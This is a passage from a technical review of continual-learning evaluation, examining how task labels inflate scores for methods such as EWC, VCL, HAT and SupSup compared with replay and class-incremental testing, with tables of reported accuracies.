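Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, questioned whether a problem with known tasks calls for continual learning at all. Using separate heads requires knowing which task each example belongs to. Anyone who knows this could usually train a separate classifier for each task and leave the old ones unchanged, so nothing would be forgotten. The objection is strongest when there are few tasks and the models take little storage. It also depends on the tasks gaining little from sharing a network, which later defenders of the task-incremental setting dispute.

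Second, they argue that the task label can hide a complete failure. Suppose a network has learned the first four pairs of Split MNIST, up to 6 and 7, and then receives an image of a 1. It may answer "7" because the digits look similar and it saw 7s more recently. The task label rules out 7, so the network can score well on the first task even if it would mistake every 1 for a 7 without the label.

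They proposed five requirements, or desiderata, for a continual learning test:

- **Cross-task resemblances.** Some inputs from later tasks should look enough like old classes that the network at first confidently misclassifies them.
- **A shared output head.** If each task has its own outputs, the paper should say so prominently.
- **No task labels at test time.**
- **No retraining on old tasks.** This rules out even a small store of old examples, which privacy law might forbid.
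- **More than two tasks.** A method that survives one change of task may fail after several.

The first and fourth requirements matter in a hospital, for example, where new patients will resemble the old ones but differ enough to cause forgetting, and where the hospital may have to delete old patient records. Farquhar and Gal did not expect every experiment to meet all five requirements, but they wanted researchers to state which ones they had dropped. They accept, for instance, that Nguyen and colleagues had reason to assume task labels and keep some old data, because that work was mainly about fast adaptation to new tasks. Still, Farquhar and Gal wrote that nobody had yet shown a regularization method performing well in a test that met all five.

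### What the stored examples were doing

Their main experiments took apart variational continual learning (VCL), the method of Nguyen and colleagues. VCL is a Bayesian form of parameter regularization. Instead of a single value for each weight, it learns a probability distribution, which is narrow where the data have pinned the weight down. The distribution after one task becomes the prior, or starting assumption, for the next. For task t, VCL maximizes

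L_t = Σ_n E[log p(y_n | ω, x_n)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

The first term measures how well the weights ω, drawn from the new distribution q_t, predict the labels of the current task. The second is a penalty that grows as q_t moves away from the previous distribution q_{t−1}. If it could be computed exactly, q_{t−1} would contain all the information about the weights that the earlier data provided. VCL has to approximate it, and treats each weight as independent of the others.

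Nguyen and colleagues had also offered a version with a coreset, a small set of stored examples on which the network trains again just before the test. Farquhar and Gal used 40 images per task. To separate the effect of the prior from that of the coreset, they added a version that kept the coreset but reset the prior to its original state before each task. A fourth method, variational generative replay, also kept the original prior. For each class, it trained a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate its training data, and mixed the imitations into later training. *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) sets out the theory behind this comparison.

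| Method | Prior for each new task | Training data | Split MNIST without the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | Previous distribution | Current task | Forgets old tasks completely |
| VCL with coreset | Previous distribution | Current task and coreset | Retains much of the old tasks |
| Coreset only | Original | Current task and coreset | Same as VCL with coreset |
| Generative replay | Original | Current task and imitations | 96% average accuracy |

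With the label, all four performed well, and so did EWC. Without it, EWC and plain VCL forgot every task but the latest. VCL with a coreset did no better than the coreset alone, which suggests that the prior carried no useful knowledge of the old digits. VCL, its two coreset versions and EWC showed the same pattern on Fashion MNIST, which replaces the digits with ten kinds of clothing.

A penalty can help once the network has some old data for comparison, even if VCL's prior added nothing in Farquhar and Gal's test. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty to stored examples improved results by 5 or 6 points on MNIST and about 21 on CIFAR-100.

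The successful methods also had drawbacks. A coreset violates the fourth of the five requirements. Generative replay keeps no real images, but it took 52 minutes, including 34 to train the generators, against about 7 for VCL with a coreset. Adel likewise names the generator as the main reason generative replay needs much more computation. On digits, however, a reduced version took 10 minutes and reached 90 percent accuracy, still more than VCL.

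### Removing the other answers only at the test

Moving from separate heads to a shared one can change both training and testing. During training, the outputs for all ten digits compete, so a network learning 8s and 9s also learns to give the other eight digits a probability near zero. During testing, it must choose among all ten. Farquhar and Gal changed both for VCL, so its collapse cannot be attributed to the test alone.

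To isolate the effect of the oracle, a researcher can train the network with all ten outputs and then mask, or ignore, those of the other tasks when choosing the answer. Suppose a network that has just learned 8s and 9s receives a 1 and produces these invented probabilities:

| Answer | All ten outputs | Only 0 and 1 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.02990 | – |
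| 9 | 0.97000 | – |

The network outputs "9" without the mask and "1" with it. If the same happens for every image from the old tasks, the same weights give 0 percent accuracy on those tasks without the mask and may give close to 100 percent with it.

Farquhar and Gal trained generative replay with shared outputs throughout, because each batch mixed several tasks, and used the task label only to select predictions. The label could add little, since the method already scored 96 percent without it. It made a much larger difference for EWC, which went from completely forgetting the old tasks to roughly matching every other method. The paper's appendix gives EWC the same configuration in both experiments, which suggests that here too the label changed only the choice of answers. If the training was indeed the same, EWC's hidden layers could still separate 0s from 1s, and its score with the label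 hid the fact that it never gave either answer without it.

The penalty accounts for only part of that surviving ability, and a test that supplies the task label leaves little room to distinguish a good method from a poor one. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, a network with no protection against forgetting reached 90.3 percent on MNIST once it had the label, so the best regularization method could improve on that by only 9 points. *Continual Learning for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) reported a similar result for networks designed for sequences such as speech. With separate heads, these networks retained most of their earlier knowledge even when trained naively on one task after another. The length of the input sequences, which affected the single-headed results, also no longer mattered.

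### Permuted MNIST, an easy test without the label

A test can be easy even when the task label is withheld. VCL did well on Permuted MNIST, which uses images with scrambled pixels and which researchers normally run without the label. Farquhar and Gal thought this test was too easy because its tasks do not resemble one another.

Their explanation concerns the first few steps of training on a new task. The error signal for output k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network trained on 1s is shown its first 7 and assigns nearly all its probability to "1". The signal at that output is then close to 1, and training strongly alters weights used for the old task. A freshly scrambled digit is unlike anything the network was trained on. If the network spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the signal at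 each wrong output is only 0.1. The penalty on changing old weights doesn't depend on the new images, so it has more influence with the scrambled digit, where the error signal is smaller.

Farquhar and Gal checked this by training VCL on one task and measuring its behaviour over the first 15 small batches of another. The average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, was 0.003 when the tasks were the first and last five digits, and 0.453 when the second task was a scrambled copy of MNIST. Over 100 runs, the error signal from new data was also much larger relative to the penalty when the digits were split, as they had predicted.

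The split and scrambled digits differ in more than how similar their tasks are. The split version introduces new classes, while the scrambled version keeps the same ten, so a network can do well on the scrambled digits without identifying the task. Van de Ven and Tolias later separated these two problems by comparing methods in the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings.

### The critics' own use of the label

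The 2018 experiments tested a handful of methods on small images, using small networks that may have distorted some results. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, the replay method iCaRL scored only 9.5 percent on CIFAR-100, far below its published performance, and they suspected that their network's features were too weak for it. Farquhar and Gal kept the boundaries between tasks sharp and visible during training, and listed blurred boundaries, overlapping tasks and much longer sequences as harder problems for later work.

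Soon afterwards, the critics used the task label in their own work. In *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019) proposed a new way to approximate the distribution over weights and tested it on Split Fashion MNIST with separate heads, which the label selects. They called this "a limited version of continual learning" but considered it adequate for comparing approximations. Their method remembered old tasks better than VCL's approximation did. Without the label, it still remembered something of the old tasks but, by their own account, did not solve the problem. They later reported that the loss for this experiment was missing a term, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

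Farquhar's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), casts doubt on even this limited use. A network with separate heads learns several functions that share some of their weights, whereas VCL and related methods model the weights of a single function. The thesis concludes that a fair test of Bayesian inference with separate heads would require a much more sophisticated probabilistic model than any existing method used.

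## The same data scored under all three settings

Chaudhry and colleagues compared results with and without the task label, as did Farquhar and Gal. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) added the domain-incremental setting and ran twelve continual learning methods on the same data, each in the settings it could handle.

The researchers kept everything else as similar as possible across the three settings. On Split MNIST, every method started from a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. For Split CIFAR-100, they used a larger network, with five convolutional layers followed by two layers of 2,000 units. They trained the convolutional layers beforehand on CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but none of the same classes, and then froze them. They ran each MNIST experiment 20 times and each CIFAR experiment 10 times. Each run used a new random seed and a new division of the classes into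 tasks. All methods had task labels during training. The main difference between settings was the output layer, which had separate heads only in the task-incremental runs.

These are the final average accuracies, in percent, for two of the methods and the two reference points. Experience replay, the simplest form of replay, here stored 100 images per class and added the loss on those images to the loss on the new data.

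| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training, no protection | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Experience replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

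With the task label, EWC and experience replay are 0.09 points apart on Split CIFAR-100, less than the standard error of either score. In the class-incremental setting, they are 29 points apart. An engineer who saw only the task-incremental scores might sensibly choose EWC because it stores no images, but in the class-incremental setting it is barely better than no protection against forgetting.

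The same thing happens with methods that are much more alike. A-GEM stores the same images as experience replay but uses them only to block updates that would increase the loss on them. On Split MNIST, A-GEM scores 0.4 points below experience replay when both are given the task label, and 24 points below it in the class-incremental setting.

### What survives at 20 percent

EWC's 20.64 percent on class-incremental Split MNIST is much more likely to reflect nearly perfect accuracy on the last two digits than weak accuracy on all ten, since a network that has forgotten everything except the last pair scores about 20 percent. The unprotected network's 19.89 percent fits this pattern, and its score hardly varied between runs, although the digits in the last pair did.

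A model could also average 20 percent by classifying a fifth of the examples in every task correctly. In 2026, de Haan and colleagues got about the same score for EWC and checked which tasks the errors came from. With an online version of EWC, nearly all output probability had moved to the most recent task, and accuracy on earlier tasks was close to zero.

The CIFAR-100 scores have the same explanation. The last task contains ten of the 100 classes. If a network classified those ten about as well as joint training does with the task label (78.78 percent) and got the other ninety wrong, it would score 7.9 percent overall. The unprotected network scored 7.71 percent and EWC scored 8.24 percent.

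In the domain-incremental setting of Split MNIST, a network that can do only the last task would score 60 percent, because chance gives it 50 percent on each of the other four. The unprotected network scored 60.13 percent. With the task label it scored 84.32 percent, so it could still distinguish many of the old pairs when the label narrowed the choice to two digits.

### Dividing the gap in two

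A task label helps any imperfect classifier, including one that has never had to learn in sequence. Joint training on Split CIFAR-100 drops from 78.78 to 49.78 percent between the task- and class-incremental settings because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten. EWC drops from 76.34 to 8.24. Its fall therefore contains two things, the harder question and a failure of continual learning. Joint training gives a rough estimate of the first:

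| | Total fall (points) | Fall in joint training | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Split MNIST | 78.42 | 1.50 | 76.92 |
| Experience replay, Split MNIST | 10.19 | 1.50 | 8.69 |
| EWC, Split CIFAR-100 | 68.10 | 29.00 | 39.10 |
| Experience replay, Split CIFAR-100 | 38.86 | 29.00 | 9.86 |

On Split MNIST, almost all of EWC's fall is a failure of continual learning. On Split CIFAR-100, EWC loses 68 points without the oracle, but 29 of those are not forgetting, because a network trained on all the data at once would lose them too. The raw difference is even more misleading for experience replay. Its fall is almost four times as large on CIFAR-100 as on MNIST, but what remains after subtracting the loss of a network trained on all the data at once is about the same on both.

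The raw difference exaggerates the oracle's effect for another reason. As in Farquhar and Gal's experiments with VCL, the output heads changed in both training and testing, so part of the difference may come from training with separate heads.

On CIFAR-100, joint training scores 46.85 percent in the domain-incremental setting, below its 49.78 percent in the class-incremental setting, although it chooses among only ten answers instead of 100. Each answer covers ten unrelated classes, one from each task. A network that could name all 100 classes could convert each name into one of the ten answers and be right at least as often, so 49.78 percent was achievable. The most likely explanation is that the coarser labels are worse for training, since the network has to learn to treat ten unrelated classes as one. The joint-training score used as a reference for a setting's difficulty therefore depends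 partly on how the network was trained.

### When withholding the label costs almost nothing

The gap between the task-incremental and domain-incremental settings can nearly vanish on other data. In their 2019 report, van de Ven and Tolias also ran Permuted MNIST, in which the pixels are scrambled. EWC's accuracy there was less than one percentage point lower in the domain-incremental setting, compared with 36 points lower on Split MNIST in the 2022 experiments.

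One reason is that the label doesn't rule out any answers, since all ten digits are possible in every task. Another likely reason is that the label selected a set of output units, while the tasks differ in the arrangement of the input pixels, which the network has to handle in much earlier layers. A label that changed those layers might well help more. The 2022 article says more generally that a separate output layer for each task is often a sensible use of the label but not always the most efficient one.

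The task label can even appear to lower accuracy. In earlier results by van de Ven and Tolias, reprinted by Hsu and colleagues, generative replay scored 92.52 percent on Permuted MNIST with the label and 95.09 percent in the domain-incremental setting. An ideal classifier could ignore a useless label, but these networks could not, because the label came with a separate head for each task. Each of those heads learned from only one task's images, while the shared head in the domain-incremental setting learned from all of them.

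In the class-incremental version, the network must also identify which scrambling was applied. Hsu and colleagues found that EWC collapsed again, from 95.38 percent accuracy with the task label to 26.32 percent without it, while joint training slipped only from 98.01 to 97.95 percent. Without the label, permuted MNIST has 100 classes, as CIFAR-100 does, but a network trained on all of them together separates them about as accurately as it separates ten. Almost all of EWC's drop is therefore a failure of continual learning. How much harder the problem becomes without the label depends on how similar the classes are, and the number of classes is a poor guide to that.

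### A second comparison, with stronger baselines

Hsu and colleagues suspected that published methods looked good partly because their competitors were poorly tuned. They used the same size of network on Split MNIST as the 2022 study did later, averaged ten runs, and tuned the strength of each penalty by a grid search. They also tried three optimizers, the rules that set the size of each weight update, for sequential training without any protection. Two of these, Adam and Adagrad, appear here:

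| Method | Task | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training with Adam | 93.46 | 55.16 | 19.71 |
| Sequential training with Adagrad | 98.06 | 58.08 | 19.82 |
| EWC | 97.70 | 58.85 | 19.80 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.56 | 64.76 | 19.67 |
| Replay of 1,100 stored images | 99.40 | 95.16 | 90.78 |
| Joint training | 99.52 | 98.59 | 97.53 |

Changing the optimizer from Adam to Adagrad raised task-incremental accuracy by 4.6 points, slightly more than adding EWC did. In the class-incremental setting, neither change made any difference. A good task-incremental score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents forgetting any better than an ordinary choice of optimizer does.

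The researchers gave replay no more extra memory than online EWC and synaptic intelligence use, which addresses the common complaint that replay does better by using extra memory. Those two methods store extra numbers for every weight in the network, about 1.1 million in all, which take up as much space as 1,100 images. By storing each pixel in 8 bits instead of 32, the researchers fit 4,400 images in the same space and raised class-incremental accuracy to 95.59 percent.

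The two studies agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Hsu and colleagues took their figures for learning without forgetting and two generative replay methods from the 2018 paper by van de Ven and Tolias. Hsu's group ran its own tests of EWC, synaptic intelligence and the replay of stored images, so the agreement on the methods in the table is independent evidence.

One result in their appendix complicates the claim that EWC fails whenever it must identify the task. In their main experiments, the network gained output units as new classes arrived. They then tried giving it all the units from the start, which requires knowing the total number of classes in advance. On Permuted MNIST, this raised EWC's class-incremental accuracy from 26.32 to 91.95 percent, without replay. Unprotected training with Adagrad rose from 29.09 to 79.50 percent, while replay stayed at about 96 percent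 either way. Their explanation is that the units for future classes start learning during the first task, when they learn only to keep their outputs low.

On Split MNIST, the same change left EWC at just under 20 percent. The 2022 study likewise found little difference between the two designs on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. The exception therefore seems to depend on tasks being as different from one another as random scramblings are. It still means that "class-incremental" does not fully describe a test, and that readers also need to know whether the final number of classes was known in advance.

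Some sequences are hard even with the task label, but five pairs of digits are too short a test to show this. Hsu and colleagues built a task-incremental sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five datasets. With a fully connected network, the accuracy of well-tuned online EWC fell from 99.95 percent after the first task to 82.06 percent after the last. With the worst penalty strength they tried, it fell to 61.06 percent, only slightly above the 58.05 percent of unprotected training with Adam.

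### Better penalties

All of these experiments are several years old, and most used small networks. Recent papers on regularization often report only class-incremental scores, so readers cannot tell how much the models would gain from a task label. The February 2026 paper by de Haan and colleagues reports scores both with and without the label. It covers Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Split Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For the last two datasets, the researchers used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 to extract features and trained only the layers after it. The table includes their own method, Equilibrium Fisher Control.

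| Method | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, class | Tiny-ImageNet, task | Tiny-ImageNet, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 95.5 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 95.5 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 4.6 |
| Equilibrium Fisher Control | 96.2 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| Replay, 200 stored images | 95.4 | 62.3 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| Joint training | 98.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

On CIFAR-10, replay is no better than sequential training when the model is given the task label, but it is 43 points better in the class-incremental setting, where the label is withheld. The old result for EWC also holds up. Even with good pretrained features, EWC still scores close to a network that has learned only the last task.

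Equilibrium Fisher Control narrows the gap between EWC and replay on CIFAR-10 from 41 points to 12. The replay baseline was fairly weak, though, because it stored only 200 images, which is 20 per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on Tiny-ImageNet. The 2022 study stored 100 per class. The method is also slow, because the network has to settle into a stable state before every weight update, and de Haan and colleagues say it scales poorly to larger networks.

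The Tiny-ImageNet columns show a limit of the subtraction used earlier. Between the two settings, EWC falls by 29.6 points and joint training by 22.0, a difference of only 7.6. Yet EWC finishes at 4.6 percent against 60.0 for joint training, so its continual learning has failed. The difference is small because EWC was already 48 points behind with the task label, so its score could not fall much more than joint training's did. Dividing each score by joint training's avoids this problem. On this measure, EWC falls from 42 to 8 percent, compared with 97 to 17 percent on Split CIFAR-100 in the 2022 study.

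Another line of work keeps EWC's penalty and repairs its estimate of which weights matter. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace a weakness to the way EWC measures importance. For the weights of an output unit k, the measure is proportional to

(p_k − y_k)²

which is the squared gap between the predicted and correct probabilities. EWC computes this after training on a task, when the network is usually confident and right. Then p_k is close to y_k for every class, so the measure is close to zero, and EWC barely protects the weights that produced the right answer.

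They fix this by reversing the sign of every score, but only while computing importance. If the correct one of ten classes has a score of 5 and the other nine have 0, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.943, so the factor above is 0.003. With the signs reversed, that probability drops to 0.0007 and the factor rises to 0.999. The factor for each wrong class is only 0.012, so the penalty now mainly protects the weights for the correct class.

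On CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks, this raised final class-incremental accuracy from 10.6 to 29.4 percent. The gain was larger, from 11.5 to 44.9 percent, in a "big start" version, in which the first task contains 50 classes and ten later tasks add five each. A big start favours methods that hold weights in place, since the network sees half of the classes together and can learn to tell them apart in the ordinary way.

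In this big-start test, the repaired EWC also beat a replay method. Its average incremental accuracy was 60.9 percent, against 54.2 for the better of two versions of iCaRL, which stored 20 images per class. That average includes the early stages, so it favors any method that retains what it learned at the start. Liu and Chang warn that comparing methods that store examples with methods that don't can be misleading, and say they did not intend their method to be state of the art.

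A large improvement over EWC may also partly reflect how well the researchers ran EWC. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) reports a final class-incremental accuracy of 30.9 percent for ordinary EWC on CIFAR-100 with ten steps. This is nearly four times its score in the 2022 study, and slightly more than the repaired version scored in ten equal tasks. Architecture, optimizer and training time all vary between such papers, and Hsu and colleagues had earlier found a wide gap between EWC's best and worst settings.

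*REDAR* (Ayanthi, Priyasad and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the penalty's strength before each new group of classes instead of fixing it in advance. The penalty is functional, meaning that it discourages changes in the network's outputs. A small reinforcement learning agent chooses the strength based on current accuracy and statistics of the incoming data. The agent cannot train on old data, so it trains on imitation sequences built from the first group of classes. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, this reduced forgetting compared with fixed strengths.

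EWC can also protect a small trainable part of a system while the rest stays frozen. *PatchAdaNet* (Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) learns features such as edges and textures from separate images, freezes them, and applies EWC only to the layers trained on top. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, its better version scored 32.0 percent without stored images, against 22.7 for the best replay method it was compared with, which stored 100 images in all. The replay scores come from another paper, not from new runs. After every task, *PatchAdaNet* also trains a new linear classifier over all the classes seen so far. It is hard to see how this could work without labelled images of the old classes, and if it used them, the comparison would be unfair to replay.

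The same paper is one of the few recent ones to report scores in both settings. On miniImageNet, split into 20 tasks of five classes, the better version reached 57.0 percent when given the task label. Its tests with different class orders, which appear to be class-incremental, averaged 25.0 percent. Without a joint-training score on the same data, we can't tell how much of this 32-point drop comes from the harder question.

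### Whether class-incremental learning needs replay

Class-incremental learning does not require replay in general, although van de Ven and Tolias concluded in 2019 that it seemed to. Some of the evidence comes from the 2022 article. A generative classifier, which represents each class with a generative model, uses no replay. On Split CIFAR-100 it scored 46.83 percent, 9 points more than experience replay and 3 less than joint training, although it used a larger total network. Learning without forgetting, which also stores no images, scored 25.57 percent, three times as much as EWC.

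Replay was not always enough either. Deep generative replay scored 90.35 percent on class-incremental Split MNIST but only 9.67 percent on Split CIFAR-100. Generating small photographs is much harder than generating digits, and when the generated images of old classes are poor, the network has little to compare the new classes with.

By 2022, van de Ven and colleagues had widened the claim to replay or template-based classification. The recent penalties cast some doubt on this version too, because Equilibrium Fisher Control and the repaired EWC use neither and still do far better than a network that remembers only its last task. But that is a weak standard. On CIFAR-10, Equilibrium Fisher Control is still 42 points below joint training, and even the small replay memory beats it on all three datasets. No weight penalty in these studies comes close to joint training in the class-incremental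 setting.

Replay remains a strong default where storing data is allowed. *Layers Matter* (2026) found that replay beat EWC on Split CIFAR-100 with two sizes of ResNet and memories of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 images. EWC scored 45 to 56 percent on these networks, which looks much more like a task-incremental result than a class-incremental one. If so, replay can have an advantage even when the task label is available, unlike in the near-tie of 2022. The paper also notes that a penalty still works where privacy rules forbid storing old data.

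*TAP* (2026), the strongest recent counterexample to the 2019 conclusion, starts from CLIP, a large pretrained model of images and text. It keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and stores no old images. In class-incremental tests on aircraft types and on scenes, it scored 1.2 and 4.6 points higher than the best replay method on each dataset, although the replay methods kept 20 images per class. The frozen encoders cannot forget, and CLIP had learned from a large and varied collection of images before the first task, so its features may already separate classes that appear in different tasks.

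## Predicting the task instead of being told it

A method that needs the task label can still work when it isn't given one if another component predicts the label from the input. This matters most for methods such as HAT and SupSup, which use masks to reserve part of a network for each task and forget almost nothing. If a predictor could reliably choose the right mask, these methods would keep their high task-incremental scores without being given the task label.

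How well a predictor can identify the task depends heavily on the data. Simple predictors come within about two points of the oracle when each task is a whole dataset, but the gap is usually much larger when the tasks are pieces of one dataset. Some published predictors also have an easily missed advantage because they examine several test inputs known to share a task.

### How the predictors work

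Expert Gate, a system from 2017, trains a separate autoencoder for each task. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from that code, which it does best for inputs similar to its training data. To classify a new image, Expert Gate runs it through every autoencoder and picks the task whose autoencoder has the smallest reconstruction error. This fails when an autoencoder generalizes too well. For example, one that has learned pen strokes from 0s and 1s may also reconstruct a 7 quite accurately. Kim and colleagues report that Expert Gate reached only 43.2 percent accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST.

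A second approach needs no extra network. The system runs the image through the classifier once per task, each time with that task's mask or head, and computes the entropy of the resulting class probabilities:

H_t = −Σ_y p_t(y) log p_t(y)

Low entropy means that the classifier is confident, so the system picks the task with the lowest value. But networks trained with cross-entropy are often confident about unfamiliar images too. Roy, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions*, expected that if the image changed slightly, a classifier for the wrong task would tend to switch to another answer, while the right one would keep its answer. They therefore make several altered copies of the image, average each task's predictions over the copies, and compute the entropy of the average.

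Here are some invented probabilities for a picture of a cat:

| | First copy | Second copy | Average | Entropy, first copy | Entropy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: cat, dog | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Task 2: cow, horse | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The system would choose the second task from the first copy alone, because that task's classifier is more confident. Averaging over the copies shows that this classifier's predictions are inconsistent, so the system chooses the first task.

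A third approach stores prototypes of each task. A frozen, pretrained network turns each image into a vector of features. When a new task arrives, the system groups its vectors into clusters and stores the centre of each cluster, the prototype, with the task's number. At test time, it finds the prototype nearest to the new image's vector and predicts that prototype's task. A Gaussian mixture refines this by also storing how widely each cluster spreads, so an image can be assigned to a broad cluster even if the centre of a narrow one is closer.

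Rios and Itti (2020), in *Lifelong Learning Without a Task Oracle*, emphasize that adding a new task's prototypes leaves the old ones unchanged. This is an advantage because learning to identify tasks is itself a continual learning problem, and an ordinary network that learned it one task at a time would forget the earlier tasks.

The fourth approach uses out-of-distribution detection, which the theory section connected to task prediction. Each task's classifier also produces a score for how much an input resembles its training data. The score can be as simple as the classifier's highest class probability or its highest output before the softmax. The system then either picks the task with the best score or converts the scores into the task probabilities used in the product formula.

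Lin and colleagues instead estimate the likelihood ratio that the theory section introduced. Their method, TPL, has these steps:

1. While learning a task, the network also trains on an extra class called "others", which contains stored examples from earlier tasks.
2. At test time, the system computes the image's features with each task's part of the network in turn.
3. For each task, it measures how close those features are to the nearest of the task's class centres, allowing for the spread of the data.
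4. It measures how far the features are from the nearest stored examples of all the other tasks, and adds this distance to the closeness score from step 3. An image scores highly if it is near this task and far from the rest.
5. It combines the result with the classifier's highest raw output, in such a way that a high value of either one is enough for a high total.
6. A softmax over the tasks turns the totals into task probabilities. The system multiplies these by the class probabilities within each task and chooses the class with the largest product.

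Both parts of the final score improve accuracy. HAT with a pretrained network averaged 63.4 percent across five image benchmarks. Adding only the likelihood ratio raised this to 71.3 percent, adding only the highest raw output raised it to 68.7, and adding both raised it to 76.2.

### Rankings that change without the label

Kim and colleagues tested HAT and SupSup with and without the task label, alongside DER++, a replay method. All three methods used the same type of network on each dataset, and the scores are averages over five runs. DER++ stored 200 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the larger datasets, while HAT and SupSup stored none. Without the label, the researchers took the largest output across all the heads, in effect using the highest raw output as the detector.

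| Data | HAT, with label | SupSup, with label | DER++, with label | HAT, without | SupSup, without | DER++, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 tasks | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 96.7 | 96.6 | 92.0 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 84.0 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 85.0 | 91.6 | 86.6 | 25.6 | 34.7 | 46.6 |
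| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | 63.8 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 30.5 |

On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, HAT and DER++ tie at 84.0 percent with the task label, but DER++ leads by almost 13 points without it. The tie is less exact than it looks, because the DER++ score has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. On MNIST, HAT leads DER++ by 0.2 points with the label and trails it by 13.4 without. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, SupSup leads DER++ by 5 points with the label and trails it by 12 without.

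The ranking does not always change, since SupSup is the best of the three on Tiny-ImageNet in both settings. But nobody could have known this from the task-incremental scores alone, so they are a poor basis for choosing a method when the system must identify the task itself.

Dividing each score without the task label by the score with it makes the difference clearer. Since adding the label never makes a correct answer wrong, this ratio is the share of correct answers that remain correct without the label. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the share is 64 percent for DER++, 51 percent for SupSup and 49 percent for HAT. DER++ can compare old and new classes through its stored images, whereas HAT and SupSup train each head separately.

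HAT and DER++ also differ in how they train, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of task prediction. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by applying twelve out-of-distribution scores to the same network, a pretrained image model that had already learned its tasks with HAT. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy with the task label is 95.7 percent whichever score is used. Without the label, the score is used to select the task, and accuracy ranges from 48.6 to 72.8 percent depending on the score. Eight further detection methods, which also changed the training, had accuracies of 95.4 to 95.8 percent with the label and 56.2 to 67.6 percent without it.

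When Lin and colleagues divided the same hundred classes into 20 tasks instead of ten, accuracy with the task label rose to 97.5 percent, since each decision now involved five classes instead of ten. Accuracy without the label fell to between 22.9 and 69.8 percent, depending on which of the twelve scores was used. A researcher can therefore raise task-incremental accuracy by cutting the data into smaller tasks, even though this makes the correct task harder to predict.

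### What a better detector gains

Kim and colleagues then replaced the per-task classifier in HAT and SupSup with CSI, a stronger out-of-distribution detection method. CSI uses rotated copies of the training images as examples of what does not belong. It trains the network to bring the features of images from the same class together and push other features away. This helps the network learn to reject unfamiliar inputs, even though it has no images from other tasks.

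On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, SupSup's accuracy without the task label rose from 44.6 to 65.1 percent, and HAT's rose from 41.1 to 63.3. Both overtook DER++ without storing any images. On MNIST, SupSup improved from 70.1 to 80.7 percent but remained well behind DER++.

CSI also improves classification within each task, so only part of the gain comes from better task prediction. With the task label, CSI raised SupSup's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 87.9 to 93.0 percent. The share of this accuracy that SupSup kept without the label rose from 51 to 70 percent, which accounts for most of the 20.5-point gain in accuracy without the label. If the share had stayed at 51 percent, accuracy without the label would have risen only to about 47 percent.

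The usual measure of a detector is AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random image from its own task than to a random image from another. SupSup's average AUC was 79.2 percent originally and 86.8 percent with CSI. Across the 20 detection methods Lin and colleagues tried, class-incremental accuracy rose almost linearly with AUC. An extra point of AUC was associated with 1.5 to 3.4 extra points of accuracy, depending on the dataset.

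This trend has exceptions. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the detector ODIN had an AUC of 89.8 percent and led to 61.7 percent accuracy. A detector based on the distance to class centres had a lower AUC, 86.9 percent, but led to 69.0 percent accuracy. AUC measures each detector separately, so it does not capture the mismatched scales between detectors described in the theory section.

Even a very good task predictor is unlikely to match the task-incremental score. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, TPL reached 76.5 percent, about 19 points below the 95.7 percent that HAT reached with the task label on the same pretrained model. But joint training on all hundred classes reached only 82.8 percent. About 13 of the 19 points therefore reflect the difficulty of choosing among a hundred classes instead of the ten in a known task. A better continual learner might recover the other 6.

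### Whole datasets and pieces of one dataset

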